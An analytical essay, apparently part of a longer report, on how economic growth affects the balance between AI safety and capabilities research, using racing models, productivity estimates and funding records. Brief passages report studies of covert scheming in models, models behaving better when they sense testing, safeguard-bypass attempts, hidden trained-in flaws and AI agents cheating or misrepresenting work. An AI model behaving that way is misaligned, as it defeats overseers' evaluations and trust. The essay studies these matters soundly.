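Firms in these examples choose once, but real competitors respond to each other. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two firms that can change speed at any time. A safety threshold, which could stand for alignment research or the readiness of institutions, advances at a fixed fraction g of the firms' top speed. Both firms face a hazard that would end their profits, but only while the leading firm is past the threshold.

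If a firm's profit rises at rate α when it advances at top speed and falls at rate β when its rival does, the possible outcomes depend on the hazard. Below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms can't sustain a permanent slowdown to the pace of safety. Above (1 − g)α, they can sustain the slowdown, and permanent racing is no longer an equilibrium. Between these cutoffs, both are equilibria, so the firms may get stuck in a race even though both would prefer to slow down.

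The model has no budgets and no development costs, so resources can enter only through the speeds. If growth speeds up safety alone, g rises, both cutoffs fall and pacing becomes easier to sustain. Broad acceleration has a less welcome effect. Suppose α is 8 percent a year, β is 4 percent, g is one half, and the hazard above the threshold is a constant 3 percent a year. The cutoffs are 2 and 4 percent, so the firms can sustain pacing. If the firms' top speed and the pace of safety both double, the cutoffs double to 4 and 8 percent, and a permanent slowdown becomes impossible to sustain. (This calculation applies the paper's formula and assumes a discount rate of 10 percent.)

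Developers now have a stronger incentive to race because their profits grow twice as much for each year of exposure to the danger. This result depends on the danger being a state risk. If it were a transition risk, the hazard would double along with the speed, and the incentives would not change.

### What the models assume about safety

The worked example assumes that equal growth in spending on speed and safety leaves the risk unchanged. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) has a more general model in which developers buy computing power and divide it between safety and performance. Higher performance can make a system harder to keep safe, which the paper measures with a "safety tax". Suppose doubling the computing power for either use would raise its output by 41 percent if nothing else changed. If each 1 percent gain in performance lowers safety by 0.5 percent, doubling both inputs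 makes systems about 19 percent safer, but if the loss is 1.5 percent, it makes them about 16 percent less safe. Growth could therefore help or hurt safety even if no firm changes its strategy.

Better safety methods can also encourage labs to move faster. Gan models a 25 percent increase in the productivity of safety research, holding each lab's safety share of computing power fixed. The chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 63 percent if labs kept their old pace. But they raise the share of computing power for capabilities research from 50 to 61 percent, so the risk falls only to 66 percent.

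None of these models fully matches how safety research happens. In the worked example, a firm's safety spending protects only its own system, although researchers publish many methods that rivals can use. Fudenberg and Koh instead assume that safety advances independently of what the firms do. Growth that paid for more safety research at universities or public institutes would therefore be beneficial in their model, but the worked example leaves out such research. Gan's labs also ignore revenue from customers while they race, though real companies can lose customers over an unsafe product. Real firms also do not know the probability of catastrophe, let alone agree on it, and finding out how they divide their resources in practice would require company records.

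Real people may not follow equilibrium strategies either. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose each round between a safe move of one step and an unsafe move of 1.5 steps that raised their own risk of a setback. Their attitude to risk did not fully explain the unsafe choices, which also depended on their early moves, their opponent's moves and fear of falling behind. The setback hurt only the player who took the risk, so the experiment can't show how people treat a shared danger. It does suggest that the distribution of growth may matter as much as its amount, because a boom that favors one company or country puts the others behind in a way that equal growth for every developer would not.

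## Measurements of research productivity

Both the racing models and the growth models rely on assumptions about how much safety a developer gets for its research effort. With a fixed safety share, broad growth raises safety at a given capability level only if λ, the parallelizability of research, is higher in safety than in capabilities. Economists have measured research productivity in many fields, but nearly all of their estimates are of a quantity other than λ.

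### What the usual method measures

To estimate the returns to research effort, economists choose a measure of output, such as the density of transistors on a chip, and a measure of input, such as the number of researchers. The simplest estimate is the growth rate of output divided by the growth rate of input. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho 2024), a survey of estimation methods, calls this the naive method and recommends it only for rough calculations.

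When knowledge grows at a steady rate, the long-run growth formula implies that dividing the growth rate of output by the growth rate of the number of researchers gives λ/(1 − φ). Many pairs of λ and φ therefore fit the same data. For example, if the number of researchers grows by 8 percent a year and output grows by 4 percent, the returns are 0.5, and every pair for which λ/(1 − φ) equals 0.5 fits.

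| λ | φ | Returns to research effort | Output growth now | Output growth just after a 10% jump in researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 0.5 | 4% | 4.4% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 4% | 4.2% |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 4% | 4.1% |

All three rows also imply that the jump eventually raises output about 4.9 percent above the old path. They differ only in how soon this happens, and that timing determines whether growth helps or hurts safety research relative to capabilities. If capabilities research matched the top row and safety research the bottom one, 10 percent more researchers in both fields would mean about 7 percent less safety progress by the time AI reached a given capability level. If the rows were swapped, there would be about 7 percent more. The naive method would show no difference between the fields in either case.

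Published work on the US economy has the same ambiguity. With a λ of 1, the data imply that 1 − φ is about 3.1, which gives returns of 0.32. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) instead uses 3/4 for λ and 2.4 for 1 − φ, which gives returns of 0.31. Both values of λ are assumptions, and we can't tell from the growth record which is better.

Researchers can separate λ from φ only if the number of people in a field changes abruptly, or at least unevenly, so that they can see how quickly output responds. Erdil and colleagues show that even with perfect data, they would need to know the level of output at four or more dates. Real data are noisy and research input mostly grows smoothly, so they often could not reject a λ of zero, which would mean that the number of researchers had no effect on the pace of progress. Nobody believes that, so the result shows how little researchers can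 learn about λ from the data. Erdil and colleagues also cite a 2020 meta-analysis by Tiago Sequeira and Pedro Neves, which found fairly strong diminishing returns to adding research input at a given time. That suggests λ is well below 1 in the fields economists usually study, but not whether it is lower in AI safety or AI capabilities.

Even the ratio depends on how we measure inputs. For a chess program, we could count the people who work on the best programs or everyone who works on game-playing software. In a new field such as AI safety, the narrow count often grows much faster because it starts from almost nothing. If safety knowledge grew by 20 percent a year, the returns would be 0.5 if we counted a core group that grew by 40 percent, and 2 if we counted a wider group that grew by 10 percent.

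### Chips and medicine

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) made the best-known measurements of research productivity in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, the source of the chip figures in the first section. They counted researchers by dividing research spending by the wages of skilled workers, then divided the growth rate of output by that count to get research productivity. The 18-fold rise in research effort on chips between 1971 and 2014 means that research productivity fell by about 7 percent a year, halving every decade. They also found that research productivity fell for crop yields and for the economy as a whole.

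Their medical cases come closest to measuring the productivity of research that protects people. The output is the years of life that people gain as fewer of them die of a disease. The input is the number of scientific publications about that disease or, more narrowly, the number that report clinical trials. Between 1985 and 2006, the years of life saved per 100,000 people for each cancer trial fell from more than eight to just over one. For breast cancer, they fell from about 16 to less than one.

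The result depends heavily on what counts as research. From 1975 to 2006, productivity in cancer research fell by 5.7 percent a year if research is measured by clinical trials, but by only 0.6 percent if it is measured by all publications. Death rates depend on smoking and screening as well as on new treatments. The decline could again come from crowding among trials or from easy discoveries running out.

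Productivity in cancer research rose substantially between 1975 and the mid-1980s before it fell, and that early rise may matter more for AI safety than the overall decline. A young field can become more productive as researchers develop better tools and learn which questions to ask. If safety research is at that stage, its φ could be above zero for some time, which would make early work especially valuable. We still could not tell from φ whether extra people help safety more than capabilities, because that depends on λ.

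Ando, Bessen and Wang (2025) dispute the general finding in *The Rising Returns to R&D*. They used census data on US manufacturers from 1976 to 2018 and found that a given percentage increase in research spending raised a company's productivity by more than it used to. They attribute slow overall growth to rivalry, with new technology making older technology obsolete faster. The two findings are compatible if much of one company's gain is another's loss. This is a reason not to use company data to estimate λ for a whole field. An AI developer might gain a lot from doubling its research staff, while the field gains much less because the developer's rivals are making the same discoveries.

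### Estimates for AI software

Researchers usually measure progress in AI software by how much less computing power a model needs to reach a fixed level of performance. Most of them want to know whether progress would speed up by itself once AI systems did all the research. In the simplest models of this process, progress would speed up if the returns to research effort were above 1, meaning that each doubling of effort would more than double the quality of the software and therefore the automated workforce.

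Erdil and colleagues estimated the returns for Stockfish, an open-source chess program, from changes in its efficiency over about a decade. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, 2025) compared how fast software improved in several domains with how fast research input grew. Davidson later made a separate estimate with Thomas Houlden. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill measured input by the number of published authors in a subfield. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) divided a threefold annual gain in software efficiency by roughly threefold annual growth in staff and chips. The most recent estimate, in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026), focuses on the cost of running a model rather than training one.

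| Estimate | Area | Central value | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several software domains | none given | 1–4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Language models | about 1 | none given |
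| Tadepalli | Efficiency of running models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

The central values are fairly close together, but their agreement is weaker evidence because the estimates rely on similar data. The rate of software progress is also very uncertain. Tadepalli combines four estimates of it. With the same growth in researchers, the slowest would imply returns of about 0.1 and the fastest about 1.4.

These returns are several times the figure for the US economy. If these estimates are right, capabilities research responds strongly to a larger workforce in the long run. But they don't show whether safety gains or loses, because every figure in the table is an estimate of the ratio, not of λ. Tadepalli says that λ can't be identified separately from the model's other parameters.

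*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) averages Ho and Whitfill's values for λ across three subfields and gets 1.40, with a 1 − φ of 1.01. Taken literally, this average implies that 10 percent more researchers would speed up capabilities research by about 14 percent. If λ in safety were no higher than 1, broad growth that added 10 percent more researchers to both fields would reduce safety progress relative to capabilities progress by at least 3.7 percent.

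But a λ above 1 is hard to believe in a field where several companies chase the same results in secret. A more likely explanation is that computing power grew along with the number of researchers, and leaving it out of the calculation inflates the estimate of λ. Chan and colleagues warn of this kind of confounding. So the 1.40, which is the only direct estimate of λ for capabilities research in this literature, is probably too high as a measure of what researchers contribute.

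### People or computing power

Economic growth can add people and chips at different rates, so its effect on research depends on which is scarce. In 2025, Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used changes in the relative prices of researchers and experimental computing power to estimate how well AI developers can substitute the first for the second. Their result depended on what they assumed about experiments. Extra people can largely make up for a shortage of chips if researchers can learn what they need from small experiments. But if useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models, people and chips are needed in nearly fixed proportions, and extra people achieve little without more chips. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive.

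Evidence suggests that past progress depended largely on computing power. Hans Gundlach and colleagues retrained older model designs with and without particular innovations. Of the roughly 6,900-fold gain in efficiency that they could account for between 2012 and 2023, all but a factor of 2.6 came from changes that work better at larger scales. This suggests that many of the ideas would have helped little without more chips. Cunningham and colleagues suggest instead that researchers looked for ideas that work at large scale because they knew more computing power was coming. With fewer chips, they might have found other ideas. The historical record isn't enough to tell which explanation is right, and the two have opposite implications for how much a larger research workforce would achieve without more computing power.

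AI systems now supply some of the research labor, so growth in computing power also adds researchers of a kind. Tadepalli separates the share of research tasks that AI can do from the amount of work it does per unit of computing power. For progress to keep accelerating with a fixed number of chips and people, both have to improve fast enough. In Tadepalli's simulations both did in 49 percent of cases, and slow gains in efficiency were the more common obstacle. (Tadepalli cautions against reading the 49 percent as a probability, and the model leaves out the computing power that experiments need.)

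Cunningham and colleagues measure AI progress with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. They calculate that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each additional point on the index made AI research 15 percent more productive. Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold productivity gain from using its models, which comes to about 9 percent per point since early 2025 and is probably an overestimate. The gain per point seems to be rising. If it passes 15 percent, the size of the wider economy will matter much less to the pace of capabilities research than it does in the growth models, at least for a while.

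In 2026, Tom Cunningham and Manish Shetty of the evaluation group METR proposed a model in which progress is less explosive. *Does AI speed up research?* explains their model by comparing an AI agent that improves an algorithm to a robot that picks apples up to a certain height. The robot may find apples that people missed, but some are always out of its reach. Adding robots of the same height helps only until they have cleared the lower branches, after which λ is effectively zero. A taller robot, meaning a more capable AI model, can reach new branches. In March 2026, agents could apparently find improvements to leading algorithms worth about a week of a professional's work.

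The same reasoning applies to safety research. If today's models can solve the easier safety problems, extra computing power could produce a burst of progress now. Harder problems might have to wait for more capable models, which would themselves add to the danger.

### Why safety research has no unit of output

Researchers can't count AI catastrophes the way doctors count cancer deaths by age and year, because the aim is for none to happen, and a year without one could be due to good protection or luck. They can count smaller failures, such as a model that helps with a crime or deceives its user, but they don't know how these relate to the danger from a much more capable system.

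The value of a safety method also changes with the model. A filter that blocks almost every dangerous answer from today's model might fail against a model that can work out how to evade it. Gains in chip density, by contrast, last when somebody builds a better computer. Some safety work produces only a warning, such as proof that a popular training method can hide bad behavior instead of removing it. Such a warning may be among the most useful knowledge the field produces, but it doesn't lower any failure rate by itself.

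Safety benchmarks are the obvious substitute. *Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) tested how good a substitute they are by comparing dozens of language models' scores on safety benchmarks with a general capability score, built from standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. Many of the safety scores correlated strongly with general capability, so a developer could improve them by training a larger model, without doing any safety research.

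A better measure would compare models of equal capability. Suppose average scores on a safety benchmark rise from 60 to 80 over two years, but a model with the new level of capability and the old safety methods would score 75. Safety research then accounts for 5 of the 20 points. Developers could estimate this by training some new models with old safety methods. Even then, a point on the benchmark does not represent a fixed amount of safety. The rise from 75 to 80 might come from removing a serious danger or only from the model learning to recognize the test.

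Experiments on particular methods give clearer results. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) reported that filters on a model's inputs and outputs cut the success rate of automated attempts to bypass its safeguards from 86 to 4.4 percent. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen et al., 2025) found that an OpenAI model's rate of covert misbehavior in tests fell from 13 to 0.4 percent after it was trained to reason about a rule against deception before acting.

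The first result amounts to about four halvings of a failure rate and the second to about five, so one method can make a large difference. But the halvings can't be added up, because the methods address different failures. The second result is also less reliable than it appears, because the trained model recognized more often that it was being tested, and models behave better when they think they are being tested.

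Neither experiment provides an estimate of λ, which would require knowing how much sooner the method would have arrived if twice as many people had worked on it. They do provide some evidence about how stronger models help. A model has to be fairly capable before it can reason about a rule against deception, so researchers could not have tested that method on the models of 2018.

### AI agents as safety researchers

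Experiments in which AI agents do safety research are more informative, because researchers can run the same agent once or many times. In *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025), Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic asked an agent to find a hidden flaw that other researchers had deliberately trained into a model. A single investigation succeeded 13 percent of the time. The success rate was 42 percent when another agent combined the findings of many parallel investigations.

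Audits can therefore be done at least partly in parallel. Four fully independent investigations would have a 43 percent chance of at least one success, so combining many investigations worked about as well as running four independent ones and having a perfect judge pick the right answer. The rest of the potential gain from running more investigations was lost because copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, or because the right answer was hard to recognize.

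Chan and colleagues cite a more ambitious experiment, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026) by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues, in which AI systems found better solutions to a safety problem than human experts had. The problem is how to train a strong model when only a weaker one can supervise it, a stand-in for people who have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Solutions are scored by how much of the strong model's extra ability survives training on the weak model's faulty answers. Human researchers had recovered about a quarter of that extra ability, while a team of Claude agents that worked in parallel and shared their findings recovered nearly all of it within days.

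The agents made more progress when each started from a different idea than when all had the same instructions, which tended to make them converge on similar approaches. This suggests that λ depends partly on how people organize the work and isn't a fixed property of safety research. However, the winning method brought no clear improvement when the researchers tried it on a full-scale commercial model, so the rapid rise in the score did not mean an equally rapid rise in usable safety knowledge.

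Both experiments use problems that a computer can score, and such problems are unusually easy to divide among many agents. These problems may be a small part of safety research, while capabilities research has many of them. AI systems also sometimes cheat on tasks and misrepresent their work, as Chan and colleagues note. Researchers usually discover a false result in capabilities research when the new model performs badly, but they might not discover one in safety research until the method fails in use.

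In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Benjamin Jones argues that how much AI speeds up a field depends on the share of research tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how much the remaining tasks slow down the whole process. Suppose AI does its tasks ten times as fast as people do, and the other tasks take as long as before. If AI does 80 percent of the work in capabilities research and 50 percent in safety research, capabilities research becomes about 3.6 times as fast and safety research about 1.8 times as fast. The amount of safety progress made by the time AI reaches a given capability level would then fall by about half.

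These shares are invented, but they show that a difference in how much AI helps each field could matter far more than a difference in λ, which changed safety progress by a few percent in the earlier examples. AI could also help safety more than capabilities. Agents are good at tedious work such as testing thousands of conversations for signs of deception, and safety researchers could try many more ideas if each experiment took less of their time. No published measurement compares the speed-up in the two fields.

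### What would settle the comparison

Current evidence gives no good reason to assume that λ is higher or lower in capabilities research than in safety research. Computing power probably inflates the only figure for capabilities research, and there is no comparable figure for safety research. Agent experiments are evidence against Yudkowsky's picture of safety as a single chain of insights, at least for audits and problems with a clear score, but they provide little evidence about the theoretical work he had in mind.

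λ may not be constant in either field. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that the usual models go wrong when the number of researchers becomes very large. No number of engineers could double a factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to build and test some improvements before they could start on others. At any time there is a limit to how many researchers a field can use, and it rises only as people find better ways to divide and combine the work. Capabilities research is much larger and might reach its limit first, in which case further growth would favor safety. But it also has more money to spend on raising the limit.

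Trammell writes that this question has "barely been studied." Trammell proposes an experiment in which researchers give larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measure each group's progress in a fixed time. Because every group would start with the same knowledge, the experiment would separate the effect of crowding from the effect of harder problems.

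The same design could work for safety without a unit for safety progress if researchers measured how long each group took to reach the same result instead of how much progress it made. If ten times as many agents cut the time from 20 days to 5, λ is about 0.6, and if they cut it only to 10 days, λ is about 0.3. Giving the same agents and computing power to matched sets of problems from the two fields would provide the first direct comparison of λ in safety and capabilities. Some of the problems would have to be ones that agents can't score automatically, with human experts as judges, or the results would apply only to the easiest part of safety research.

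AI companies could supply evidence about human researchers more cheaply. Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much more progress their teams would make with twice the researchers, with twice the computing power, and with both. If companies asked managers of safety and capabilities teams separately, the answers would be guesses at how much each field would gain from more people and computing power. Companies could also publish what each kind of team spends on people, on experiments and on running AI agents. A company that spends its money well puts more into the inputs that add more to its research, so the shares of spending would show how much computing power matters relative to people in each field. They would not show the overall effect of adding more of both, which would still require the experiments.

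## Records of money, people and computing power

AI companies publish little about how they divide their staff and spending between safety and capabilities research, but company accounts, conference papers, job postings and lists of grants are public. We can use these to estimate how much general growth reaches AI research, and whether safety's share has risen or fallen as the field has grown.

### How much general growth reaches AI

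AI investment has grown so much faster than the economy that economic growth explains very little of the increase. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) adds up the capital spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle, which pay for most AI data centers. The total was $155 billion in 2022 and is forecast to reach $755 billion in 2026, or 2.4 percent of US GDP. GDP in current dollars grew by about 24 percent over those four years. If the companies' spending had grown at the same rate, it would be about $190 billion in 2026, so GDP growth accounts for roughly 6 percent of the increase.

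These totals include spending outside the United States and some that has nothing to do with AI, such as Amazon's warehouses. Juniewicz (2026), in *The AI boom has doubled computing infrastructure's share of US GDP*, uses a narrower definition and puts AI investment within the United States at about 0.8 percent of GDP in early 2026. Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027* uses a wider count and forecasts that nine American and Chinese cloud companies will spend $957 billion in 2026, about twice as much as in 2025. Meanwhile, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) expects world economic growth to slow from 3.5 percent in 2025 to 3.1 percent in 2026, as Kurtenbach (2026) reports in *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year*.

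Suppose the economy grows by one extra percentage point a year for ten years, which makes it about 10 percent larger. If AI developers therefore spend 10 percent more, they can buy 10 percent more computing power. If their computing power doubles every six months anyway, they would have reached the same level about 25 days later without the extra growth. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) puts the doubling time at 5.2 months for the computing power used to train leading language models, which reduces the head start to 22 days. For all AI chips sold, which double every nine months, the head start is 38 days.

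In the opening example, 10 percent more researchers brought powerful AI forward by almost two years, because neither field was growing. When a field grows this fast, the same increase saves only weeks. Slow processes such as lawmaking would also have only those weeks less before powerful AI arrives.

Even this may overstate the effect, because AI spending doesn't have to rise in proportion to GDP. The five companies spent slightly less in 2023 than in 2022, although the US economy grew. Money also isn't always what limits their spending. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) notes that Microsoft cut its planned 2026 spending by $5 billion because outside suppliers delivered capacity late.

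Causation also runs from AI to growth. Lawder (2026) reports in *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook* that the IMF expects AI investment to offset the damage from the war in the Middle East and high oil prices. Wachter and Wachter attribute about a fifth of US growth in the year to late 2025 to AI spending. A simultaneous rise in growth and AI investment is therefore weak evidence that growth caused the investment.

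### If AI spending reaches a limit

GDP and AI are only loosely linked because AI still takes a small share of national income, and companies can raise that share, though not forever. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of training leading models rises 3.5-fold a year, while a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much chip performance as it did the year before. Together these account for the fivefold annual growth in training compute.

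If spending reached a ceiling and then grew only as fast as the world economy, training compute would grow about 1.5-fold a year and double every 19 months. A 10 percent larger economy would then reach a given amount of computing power about 80 days sooner, instead of 22. The assumption that spending rises in proportion to GDP would also be much more realistic.

No one knows where that ceiling is. Telecommunications investment peaked at about 1.5 percent of US GDP in the late 1990s, and AI spending has already passed that. Wachter and Wachter expect the five companies' spending to grow by 44 percent in 2027, to 3.4 percent of GDP. If it kept growing at that rate, it would reach 10 percent of GDP around 2030.

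A slowdown could begin sooner. *Slowdown After 2028* predicts that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that each tenfold increase in a developer's computing power adds about a year to construction time. On that estimate, the first trillion-dollar cluster of AI chips would arrive around 2035 instead of 2030. As long as construction time is the limit, a richer economy again makes little difference.

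Safety research costs far less than capabilities research, so it could keep growing quickly after capabilities spending had reached a limit. Safety's share of spending could then rise without anyone cutting capabilities research.

### People

Population growth affects AI research only after the more than twenty years it takes a child to become a researcher. Meanwhile, the field grows by drawing in students and people from other subjects. The three leading machine learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, accepted 2,701 papers in 2019 and 12,249 in 2025. That is an increase of about 29 percent a year, while the world's population grew by about 1 percent a year.

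China's record shows that population growth and AI safety research have little to do with each other over a few years. China's population has been shrinking since 2022, but the number of English-language AI safety articles with an author in China grew by 365 percent between 2019 and 2024, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory, a data project at Georgetown University. The increase for the United States was 66 percent, though American authors still contributed to more of the world's safety articles over the whole period, 21 percent compared with China's 12 percent.

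If the world's population were 10 percent larger and the same fraction of people went into AI, the field would reach a given size about four and a half months sooner, assuming the number of researchers grows as fast as the number of AI conference papers. The effect on computing power would be smaller, because computing power grows faster than the number of researchers. But the extra people would have to have been born a generation ago.

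Migration affects AI research much faster than births do. When a researcher changes country, the world total stays the same, but the researcher may get more computing power or work on something else. If 1,000 AI researchers move from a country where 2 percent of the field works on safety to one where 6 percent does, and their own share working on safety rises to match, the world gains 40 safety researchers. Article counts can't be used to determine whether migration raises or lowers the number of safety researchers in practice, because they don't show how many AI researchers each country has. The leading developers employ so few people that visa rules for several thousand specialists could matter more in the next decade than the birth rates of whole countries.

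AI agents are further weakening the link with population, because their number depends on computing power. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, has recently doubled about every month. The world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year. Agents also make the share of researchers who work on safety a less reliable measure of safety effort, because a company could have 5 percent of its human researchers in safety but use only 1 percent of its agents there.

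### How large the safety share is

The answer depends on what we count, and the measures disagree about how much the share has changed.

| Measure | Earlier figure | Latest figure | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers at three leading conferences | 0.3% in 2019 | 8.3% in 2026 | Companies keep much capabilities research secret |
| Staff at four leading developers | No comparable figure | 3.4% in March 2026 | "Safety" has no fixed meaning, and the total includes sales staff |
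| Safety grants relative to five companies' capital spending | 0.15% in 2025 | 0.25% expected in 2026 | Leaves out the companies' own safety research |
| Computing power | 20% promised by OpenAI in 2023 | No reliable public figure | Training can make a model both safer and more capable |

The figures for papers come from a language model that classified all accepted papers based on their titles and abstracts. The share was still only 1.5 percent in 2023, then rose to 4.2 percent in 2024 and 6.1 percent in 2025. The 2026 figure leaves out NeurIPS. The largest topic is interpretability, the study of how AI systems work inside.

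Part of this rise may come from secrecy. Suppose researchers publish 1,000 capabilities papers and 50 safety papers, making safety 4.8 percent of the total. If companies then withhold half of the capabilities papers, the safety share rises to 9.1 percent, even though no researchers have switched fields. Secrecy is unlikely to explain most of the increase, because the number of safety papers itself rose from 9 in 2019 to 744 in 2025.

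The definition of safety matters even more. ETO's figures imply about 56,000 safety articles worldwide between 2019 and 2024, roughly a hundred times as many as the three conferences accepted. ETO covers far more publications and probably also uses a broader definition. Even so, ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket*, with data through 2023, found that safety research was growing fast but still a very small part of AI research.

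*Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (Olson, 2026) roughly estimates how many staff at the leading AI companies work on safety. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error* reports the estimate as about 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. About 200 of the 373 are at OpenAI and only two or three are at xAI. Counts of technical safety researchers alone can be far lower, and one for 2025 lists just 15 at OpenAI.

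The 11,000 employees are a poor basis for comparison, because most of them probably don't do research. Denain and Hutcheson (2026), in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, found that research made up 12 percent of open positions at Anthropic and 7 percent at OpenAI, while sales and related roles made up 31 and 28 percent. If a quarter of the 11,000 did research, and all 373 safety staff were among them, the safety share of researchers would be nearly 14 percent. Hiring more salespeople would also lower the 3.4 percent figure without affecting research.

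The trend in staff numbers is less encouraging than the trend in papers. By rough counts, organizations that work on AI safety, including the safety teams of some companies, had about 300 people in technical research and 100 in policy and other work in 2022. By 2025 they had about 600 in technical research and 500 in other work, including policy. Technical staff doubled, while the number of papers accepted by the three conferences rose 2.5-fold. If the number of papers is a fair guide to the size of the whole field, the share of researchers who work on technical safety may have fallen slightly.

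Both trends can be right if most new safety papers come from people these counts leave out. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a known link to a safety organization or funder. In 2026, only 150 of the 954 papers available in full did. Some links are hard to find, so the true number is higher, but researchers elsewhere clearly write a much larger share of the papers than before. Many are at universities and may spend only part of their time on safety.

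The safety share of computing power is the least known and may be the most important. In 2023 OpenAI promised a new safety team 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years, but it dissolved the team in 2024. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic now spends close to $40 billion a year on computing power and infrastructure. If Anthropic used 5 percent of that for safety research, the share Gan assumes, that would be about $2 billion a year, slightly more than all the safety grants that major funders expect to make in 2026. Unless we know how the companies use their chips, we can't say with any confidence how the safety share of all AI resources has changed.

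### Where safety money comes from

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists the main grantmakers. Their grants add up to about $570 million in 2025 and an expected $1.85 billion in 2026. Some money is counted twice, when one fund gives to another, and some of the expected grants may not happen. The largest figure for 2026, $1 billion from Coefficient Giving, also covers other catastrophic risks.

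Most of this money comes from technology fortunes. Coefficient, formerly Open Philanthropy, provided over 70 percent of the 2025 total. Its main donors are Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) distributes money from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Wendy Schmidt fund Schmidt Sciences. Research groups often depend on several of these funders. The safety organization FAR.AI, for example, received commitments of more than $30 million in 2025, and its principal supporters included Coefficient, SFF and Schmidt Sciences (*FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*, 2026).

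General growth therefore affects these grants mostly through the value of technology companies, including some that are competing to build more capable AI. Moskovitz's fortune began with Facebook, whose parent company, Meta, plans capital spending of $135–145 billion this year. Some funders try to keep financial ties to AI companies from affecting their judgment. Coefficient by default donates its shares in AI companies to a malaria charity, and the Astralis Foundation accepts no money from major AI companies. Neither policy would protect grants from a general fall in technology share prices.

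AI companies also pay for safety research directly. If each of the 373 safety staff in Olson's count costs $1 million a year, including computing power, their employers spend about $370 million, not far below Coefficient's total for 2025. The chipmaker Nvidia has promised computing power worth $250 million over five years for outside research in Britain on the safety and security of AI agents. Manifund guesses that the OpenAI Foundation, which owns a large stake in OpenAI, will spend $250 million on safety this year, but by November the foundation had not published a list of its safety grants.

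Governments provide little of the funding in these lists. The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project has a little over £27 million, some of it from companies and charities. Two US agencies, DARPA and the National Science Foundation, jointly offer university teams about $1.5 million each for a year. But governments also pay for much of the ordinary university research that produces safety papers, and lists of safety grants leave this funding out. This funding is probably the most direct way a larger economy supports safety research.

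### Booms and downturns

If safety funding rose and fell with the economy more than capabilities funding did, safety's share of funding would grow in a boom and shrink in a downturn. The record is short, and only two large safety funders have figures for several years.

| Year | Capital spending of five AI companies | Coefficient's AI safety grants | SFF's grants | Both funders relative to capital spending |
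|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $150 billion | $46 million | $33 million | 0.05% |
| 2024 | $226 billion | about $50 million | $41 million | 0.04% |
| 2025 | $381 billion | $351 million | $35 million | 0.10% |
| 2026 (expected) | $755 billion | up to $1 billion | $64 million | at most 0.14% |

The Coefficient figures for the first two years come second-hand from Longterm Wiki, an online reference work compiled partly by AI. The 2025 figure includes security and training programs, so it may cover more than the earlier figures and exaggerate the increase.

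Safety grants didn't follow the boom closely. In 2024, capital spending rose by 51 percent and the two funders' grants by about 15 percent. In 2025, capital spending rose by 69 percent and their grants roughly quadrupled, entirely because of Coefficient, as SFF gave less than the year before. SFF's total rose again this year, mainly because Moskovitz joined as a second donor. Tallinn's contribution to the main round is about $34 million, close to the total for last year's round.

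Some safety funds shrank during the boom. The Long-Term Future Fund gave $5–6 million a year until 2024 but only about $1.2 million in 2025, and closed in August 2026. Its outgoing managers partly blamed institutional friction. A fund set up by the leading AI companies in 2023 with just over $10 million also seems to be winding down. These cases suggest that a fund's management and its donors' choices can matter more than how much money is available.

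The one notable downturn began in November 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. The Future Fund, a charity financed by FTX's owners that had quickly become a large funder of AI safety work, collapsed with it. The five AI companies cut their capital spending by only 3 percent the next year. Safety funding fell much more, but the cause was trouble at one company with little connection to AI, so the episode mainly shows the danger of relying on a few donors.

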